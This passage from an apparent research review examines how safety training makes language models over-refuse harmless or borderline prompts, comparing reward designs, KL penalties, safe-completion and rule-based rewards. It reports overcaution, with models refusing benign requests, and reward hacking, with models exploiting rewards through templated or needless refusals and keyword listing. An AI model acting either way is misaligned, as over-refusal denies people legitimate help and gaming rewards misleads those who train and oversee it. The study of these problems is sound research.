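Two of the models became safer and answered more borderline questions. The third refused slightly more of them, but its compliance with harmful prompts in WildGuardTest fell from 27.1% to 0.3%. These are among the best results for contrastive training. However, CoCoNot is a fairly easy test, because the starting models already answered about nine in ten of its questions or more. The results are therefore weak evidence about prompts as difficult as those in OR-Bench's hard subset.

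The trained models also did well on ordinary instructions, where an automated judge preferred their answers to those of the original models in all three cases. Results on capability benchmarks were less consistent. GSM8K scores rose for both Qwen models but fell by 8.3 points for Llama 3.2. MMLU scores fell by between 0.1 and 2.1 points.

Zhang and colleagues removed the bonus for helpful answers in one experiment, but they did not vary the balance of harmful and safe prompts or remove the XSTest examples. The results therefore support the training method as a whole, but they don't show how much the even balance or a few hundred borderline prompts contributed.

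### Recent training runs

Recent pipelines that use a KL penalty still include safe prompts. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* aims to make safety training survive later fine-tuning. Its objective has a KL penalty, but it also relies on the 1,000 harmless prompts mentioned earlier to avoid over-refusal. The researchers found that weakening the penalty helped their method preserve its safety reward during later fine-tuning. Harmless prompts let a developer lower the penalty's weight, β, in a pipeline like this because the penalty is no longer the only protection for behaviour on safe prompts.

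Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a much larger example, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. The company trained a separate safety teacher model using SFT followed by reinforcement learning. The final model then generated responses and learned from both this teacher and another trained for coding and reasoning.

The safety data covers harmless, gray-area and harmful requests, including jailbreaks and attempts to make the model misuse tools. In the reinforcement learning stage, harmful tasks outnumber harmless ones by five to one, while the mixtures used elsewhere are even. But safety tasks made up only 5% of the teacher's reinforcement learning data. The other 95% trained the teacher on plenty of ordinary requests, though probably not on borderline ones.

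The harmless tasks did not stop refusal from spreading to harmless requests. During reinforcement learning, the teacher's refusals of harmful requests rose by 8.3% in relative terms, while its compliance with harmless ones fell by 10.5%. Compliance with harmless requests then rose by 9.9% when Reflection combined the two teachers, recovering most of the loss, but refusals of harmful requests fell by 4.4%. Overall, refusals of harmful requests ended about 3.5% higher than after SFT, and compliance with harmless ones ended about 1.6% lower.

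In Reflection's tests of conversations, the finished model complied with 81.5% of harmless requests and refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful ones. Reflection organises these tests by category of harm, so many of the harmless requests are probably borderline, and the 18.5% that the model didn't comply with is not an estimate of how often it refuses in everyday use.

In an early version of the project, Reflection AI increased the teacher from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters and kept the data and recipe the same. Over-refusal fell by 48.7% in relative terms, while the model's pass rate on harmful requests fell by only 3.1%. This is probably because a larger model can distinguish more of the prompts that a smaller one confuses. Gupta and colleagues similarly found that their smaller model refused more jailbreak-like harmless prompts, even after the same kind of mixed training. A frontier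 developer may therefore see less over-refusal from a given mixture than academics see in small models.

### Wrong labels and missing prompts

Contrastive training depends on correct labels, and borderline prompts are the hardest to label. If a developer marks a harmful prompt as safe, the model is rewarded for complying with it, while marking a safe prompt as harmful trains the model to over-refuse. When the model can't tell similar prompts apart, a few wrong labels can also change its behavior on all of them, as in the earlier example where a small change in q moved the refusal rate from 2% to 75%.

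Xue and colleagues acknowledge that their process for writing and checking matched prompts with GPT-4o can miss subtle harmful intent. It also relies on GPT-4o to judge what is safe, so prompts that GPT-4o wrongly refuses would never enter the training set. The rewriting may introduce a different problem by adding phrases such as "legally and securely". A model could learn to answer any request containing those words, which an attacker could easily exploit.

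The type of reward affects how much damage a wrong label does. AlphaAlign penalises every stock refusal of a prompt labelled safe, even when declining was the right response. TARS scores answers to such prompts with a general preference model, which might still favour a cautious reply to a dangerous request. Reflection gives its judge extra context, such as the intent behind a disguised jailbreak, which helps the judge assess the response but wouldn't correct a wrong label on the prompt. Reflection's published scoring rule has only two categories, harmless and harmful, so gray-area requests presumably fall into one or the other.

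Correct labels don't help with kinds of prompts that the training set lacks. Reflection's harmless safety tasks seem to be mostly single messages, because every multi-turn task in the set includes at least one harmful turn. If so, the set poorly represents long conversations that sound suspicious but are entirely innocent. Xue and colleagues likewise note that different applications may need their own ways of constructing matched prompts.

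Some of the most useful safe prompts are left out of training because the model refuses them too consistently. Gupta and colleagues sampled four responses to each jailbreak-like harmless prompt and kept the prompt only if the model answered at least once. For the 8-billion-parameter model, this excluded about 9% of the prompts, including the ones it was most likely to refuse. GRPO similarly can't learn to answer a prompt when every response in the group is a refusal. SFT can supply the missing answers. Reflection's SFT data includes harmless requests that look harmful, collected by repeatedly searching for prompts that the latest version of the model wrongly refused.

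## How can the reward discourage needless refusals?

When refusing a harmful prompt always earns the top reward, the reward never favors another safe response over a refusal. Ranking safe responses by usefulness can correct this, even if every training prompt is harmful. The most direct evidence comes from the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, where a hybrid reward avoided the near-total refusal seen under the guard-only reward. The earlier TARS result, in which a general preference model scored responses to harmful prompts, also supports this approach.

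### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

OpenAI used a reward of this kind for GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe two reward models that each score a response from 0 to 1. One gives a safety score, s, based on a written content policy, and the other gives a helpfulness score, h. The reward is their product:

r = h × s

A response can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal and offering safer alternatives. Doing either well is enough for a high h.

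The table applies this to three responses to a risky request, using invented scores. The last two columns show the advantages GRPO would calculate if these three responses formed a group.

| Response | Safety | Helpfulness | Product | Advantage with the product | Advantage with safety alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.51 | +0.71 |
| Safe partial answer | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | +1.40 | +0.71 |
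| Unsafe full answer | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.89 | −1.41 |

If the reward is safety alone, training reinforces the flat refusal as strongly as the partial answer. Under the product reward, the flat refusal scores below the group average, so training makes it less likely. The KL penalty would do little to prevent this. At β = 0.04, the reward gap of 0.5 between the two safe responses multiplies the reference's odds of the partial answer over the refusal by about 270,000.

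This works only if the model sometimes produces a good partial answer. If a group contains only flat refusals and unsafe answers, the refusals still score highest and training reinforces them. OpenAI's SFT stage helps by teaching the model, before reinforcement learning begins, to give direct answers, high-level answers that leave out operational detail, and refusals with alternatives.

Multiplying the scores also keeps an unsafe answer from earning a high reward by being helpful. If the trainer added them instead, the unsafe answer would get 1.0, almost as much as the flat refusal's 1.1. Even with multiplication, helpfulness can still outweigh a minor violation. An answer with such a violation might score 0.8 for safety and 0.9 for helpfulness, giving it a reward of 0.72, which is higher than the fully safe partial answer's.

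OpenAI also changed the policy behind the safety score. Under the old policy, the model had to refuse anything that resembled a request for advice on wrongdoing. Under the new one, the test is whether the response would make harm materially easier, so the model can answer a question about how car thieves work with a broad overview of well-known methods. The model should still refuse if the user states a clear intent to cause harm.

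### What safe-completion training changed

Yuan and colleagues trained two models, one with refusal training and the other with safe-completion training, using a setup similar to that of o4-mini, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model. They also compared o3, which had refusal training, with GPT-5 Thinking, but those two models differ in many other ways.

The test set contained about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. A reasoning model sorted them into benign, malicious and dual-use prompts, which could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. It also graded the responses for safety and rated the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 to 4, where a flat refusal gets 1.

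| Prompts | Safety, controlled comparison | Helpfulness, controlled comparison | Safety, GPT-5 compared with o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Similar | Small gain | Higher |
| Dual-use | Higher | Small gain | 9 points higher |
| Malicious | Similar | Gain of more than 1 point | 10 points higher |

The safe-completion model's helpfulness improved most on malicious prompts, where it offered alternatives instead of flatly refusing. This is an improvement, but over-refusal concerns benign prompts, where the gain was small. The benign prompts also came from a safety-related sample, so they are closer to borderline prompts than to ordinary ones.

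A set of 620 biology questions, including harmless ones that only looked dangerous, provides slightly better evidence on borderline prompts. In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training raised helpfulness on this set by about half a point without reducing safety. Human reviewers also compared the same two models on prompts about illicit behaviour, and judged the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%.

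None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the reward, because the SFT stage changed too. Safe-completion training can also make a model less forthcoming. In one example, a user asked for electrical specifications for igniting a material common in fireworks. o3 gave them in full, while GPT-5 withheld them and pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' data. Yuan and colleagues treat this as an improvement, though a licensed pyrotechnician might disagree.

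Later tests suggest that partial answers are still uncommon. *DUAL-Bench* (2025) measured safe completions on prompts that combine images and text, and the GPT-5 family had the highest rate at 7.9%. In *RefusalBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 directly refused 87.2% of dual-use biology prompts and partly complied with 6.8%. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini directly refused 27.2% and partly complied with 21.3%. The GPT-5.5 result doesn't show that a usefulness reward failed, because a deliberately strict policy on biology could explain it.

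### Turning rules into a score

OpenAI had already tried a more explicit way of rewarding the right kind of response. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, started with a reward model trained only on helpfulness, then added a score for following rules about refusals:

total reward = helpfulness reward + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

Most of the features φ are probabilities that a simple statement about the response is true, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user". A language model estimates each probability. Other features combine these statements into classes, such as "ideal" or "unacceptable".

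For prompts the model should refuse, the rules rank a short, polite refusal highest, a judgmental refusal lower and compliance lowest. For prompts it should answer, they rank a helpful answer highest and treat a refusal as unacceptable.

To set the weights w, the researchers generated four responses of known quality to each prompt. For every pair, they minimised max(0, 1 + R(worse) − R(better)), where R is the total reward. This loss reaches zero once the better response's reward is at least 1 higher than the worse one's. Each type of prompt has only about 20 weights, which a laptop can fit in a few minutes.

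Mu and colleagues compared this method with a helpfulness-only model and with a model whose reward also used human safety judgements. The first two results columns come from human evaluation.

| Training | Safe prompts refused | Unsafe responses | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 1.9% | 6.4% | 75.9% |
| Human safety data | 15.3% | 0% | 75.6% |
| Rule-based reward | 3.0% | 2.7% | 74.4% |

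The rule-based model refused about a fifth as many safe prompts as the model trained on human data, but it was somewhat less safe. Most of the safe prompts came from XSTest, so the refusal comparison mainly covers borderline prompts. The models' MMLU scores did not reflect the difference.

In an earlier run with the human data, the model refused every safe prompt in the evaluation. The training set included safe prompts, but only a third of the human comparisons on them contained a low-ranked refusal, so the reward model learned to score needless refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. Training on safe prompts evidently doesn't help much if the reward fails to rank refusals below answers. Mu and colleagues corrected the data by adding a refusal as a bad example to every comparison on a safe prompt, and the table uses the corrected version.

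The rules could also correct an overcautious reward model. When the researchers added them to the reward model trained on human data, the share of safe prompts that a medium-sized model answered rose by about 16 percentage points. But all of these runs included roughly as many prompts to answer as to refuse, so they don't show how the rules would work when training on harmful prompts alone.

### Combining a better reward with a penalty

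*Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* compares a better reward with a KL penalty applied only to safe prompts. The reward for a response to a safe prompt is the lower of its safety score and the average of its safety, usefulness and honesty scores, so a safe but useless response can't earn the full reward.

After training with neither measure, Qwen3-8B refused 14.4% of XSTest's safe prompts. The new reward alone reduced this to 6.6%, the penalty alone to 7.8%, and the two together to 1.2%. The overall safety averages reported for these runs don't match the method used to calculate them in the main results, so there is reason for some caution about the exact figures. Still, the pattern suggests that using both could help. Both measures need safe prompts, as does *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which rewards the model for recognising that a prompt is harmless, answering in line with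 that judgement and giving a useful answer.

### Unequal payoffs

A reward can encourage needless refusals even when it penalises them on clearly safe prompts. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer or refuse questions about images. They designed one reward to encourage refusals, then tried a revised version.

| Type of prompt | Original: refuse | Original: answer | Revised: refuse | Revised: answer |
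|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3.0 | −3.0 | +2.0 | −2.5 |
| Benign | −1.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 | +1.0 |
| Ambiguous | +2.0 | +0.5 | −0.2 | +0.5 |

Under the original reward, refusing an ambiguous prompt earns 1.5 more than answering it, whatever the image shows. With the KL penalty used in training (β = 0.04), that gap multiplies the reference policy's odds of refusing by about 10^16.

Even without prompts labelled ambiguous, the rewards favour refusal if the model can't tell risky prompts from benign ones. If a prompt has probability q of being risky, refusing earns an average reward of 3q − 1.5(1 − q) and answering earns the negative of that, so refusing is better whenever q is above one-third. In the training set without ambiguous prompts, 36% of the prompts were risky, so such a model would earn slightly more by refusing everything.

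Yao and colleagues used a larger model to judge how often responses exploited the reward, for example through needless or templated refusals. With ambiguous prompts, the rate for a 2-billion-parameter model was 48.1% under the original reward and 30.6% under the revised one. Without them, the rates for a 32-billion-parameter model were 18.3% and 11.9%. Larger models still exploited the reward, but less often. The revised reward also gave credit for matching words in a reference answer, so the improvement can't be attributed to the payoffs alone.

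*When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the model refuses a benign input. When this penalty had nearly the same weight as the safety reward, the model oscillated between refusing safe requests and complying with unsafe ones. The final design gives safety much more weight.

### Scoring the reasoning separately

Another approach is to help the model work out which requests are harmful. Kim and Kumar wanted their model to explore the harmful reading of a prompt in its reasoning before giving a safe answer. In the run described earlier, each response received a single reward for both its reasoning and its answer, and harmful reasoning spread to harmless prompts.

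Kim and Kumar fixed this by rewarding the reasoning and the answer separately. On a harmful prompt, the reward for the reasoning increases with a moderation tool's harm score, up to a cap of 0.3, and the reward for the answer depends on its safety. The trainer calculates a separate advantage for each part, so a safe answer no longer reinforces the reasoning before it. On a harmless prompt, the whole response gets a helpfulness reward. For the final model, SEAR-1.5B, they kept the KL coefficient small, at 0.001, and continued to train on harmless prompts as well to stop the model from refusing everything.

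SEAR scored 0.930 on a combined measure of safety and willingness to answer borderline prompts from XSTest and two similar sets. A version rewarded only for its answers scored 0.892, and one with a single reward for both parts scored 0.910. The measure is the quadratic mean of the safety and answering scores (the square root of the average of their squares), so it isn't an over-refusal rate. A score of 0.93 could mean 93% on both, or 98% on safety and about 88% on answering.

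SEAR's reward doesn't rank safe answers to harmful prompts by usefulness, so a flat refusal can still receive the maximum reward on those prompts. Any reduction in over-refusal has to come from the harmless prompts and from better reasoning about which prompts are harmful.

*AUDITPLAN* (2026) makes the reward for an answer depend on the plan that precedes it. The model first commits to a plan that identifies any threat in the prompt. A safe answer earns +2 after a correct plan but −0.5 after an incorrect one, which discourages refusing without understanding the prompt. Oddly, an unsafe answer after an incorrect plan earns 0, which is better than the −0.5 for a safe one. The separate safety terms in the full reward have to make up the difference.

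### Explaining without the stock refusal

The wording of refusals matters as well as their frequency. Kim and Kim, who found that stock refusals increase over-refusal, also compared other ways of wording the SFT responses to harmful prompts. The table shows the percentage of XSTest's safe prompts that each model answered, followed by the percentage of harmful prompts in MaliciousInstruct, a safety test, that it complied with.

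| Training responses to harmful prompts | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then explanation | 39 / 2 | 49 / 0 |
| Stock refusal only | 48 / 2 | 56 / 1 |
| Explanation only | 71 / 6 | 75 / 6 |
| Explanation that names the requested action | 80 / 5 | 83 / 8 |

Training on explanations alone, without the stock refusal, slightly reduced safety on this test. On four tougher safety tests, the explanation-only models did about as well as models trained on both.

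Repetition seems to be part of the problem. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" before every explanation, the Llama model answered only 44% of the safe XSTest prompts, even though the phrase isn't a refusal. Using 15 different refusal sentences instead of one raised the share of safe prompts answered from 39% to 55%. Moving the refusal sentence to the end of the response raised it to 60%.

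These results suggest another reason to avoid a reward that scores all safe responses alike, since the model can then give the same stock refusal every time. A reward could instead favour specific explanations, but Kim and Kim tested only SFT.

### When the scores are wrong

Rewarding usefulness makes training more sensitive to the safety model's mistakes. In the earlier example, a flat refusal earns 0.1, while an unsafe full answer would earn 1 if the safety model mistakenly gave it full marks. If that happens more than 10% of the time, unsafe answers earn more on average than flat refusals. They earn more than the safe partial answer only if the error rate exceeds 60%, so the danger is greatest on prompts where the model rarely finds a good partial answer. Under a safety-only reward, the refusal earns 1, which is more than unsafe answers earn on average at any error rate below 100%.

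Inaccurate graders can also increase over-refusal. Mu and colleagues found that models trained with smaller language models as graders refused more safe prompts. The smallest grader classified 44% of the test statements correctly, compared with 94% for the largest.

Extra checks don't help if a model can easily game them. Yao and colleagues added a reward for mentioning things visible in the image, checked by keyword matching. This increased reward hacking at all four model sizes, probably because a response could earn credit by listing objects without using them. When a vision-language model did the checking on a different task, chart reading, hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%.

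A model can also earn a good average reward while behaving erratically. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) tested matched versions of the same task with benign, dual-use and malicious intent, and found that models could look safe overall while changing their responses after minor rewording. Developers therefore need to check whether a model treats similar prompts consistently, as well as how often it refuses.

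### Ordinary prompts outside the training set

A reward for usefulness should reduce the spread of refusals to harmless prompts, because it gives the model less reason to refuse. But a model that learns to respond to harmful prompts with warnings, general advice and safer alternatives might start responding to harmless ones the same way. Anthropic's early models had a similar habit of suggesting therapy when it wasn't needed. The refusal rate wouldn't capture most of these partial answers, so a test would also have to measure whether the model fully answered the question.

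There is little direct evidence either way. Apart from the Qwen experiment, the reinforcement learning runs discussed here either included safe prompts or were part of a broader training programme. Yuan and colleagues tested only safety-related prompts. Mu and colleagues also trained on ordinary prompts, but checked general abilities with capability benchmarks, which would miss needless warnings in everyday answers.
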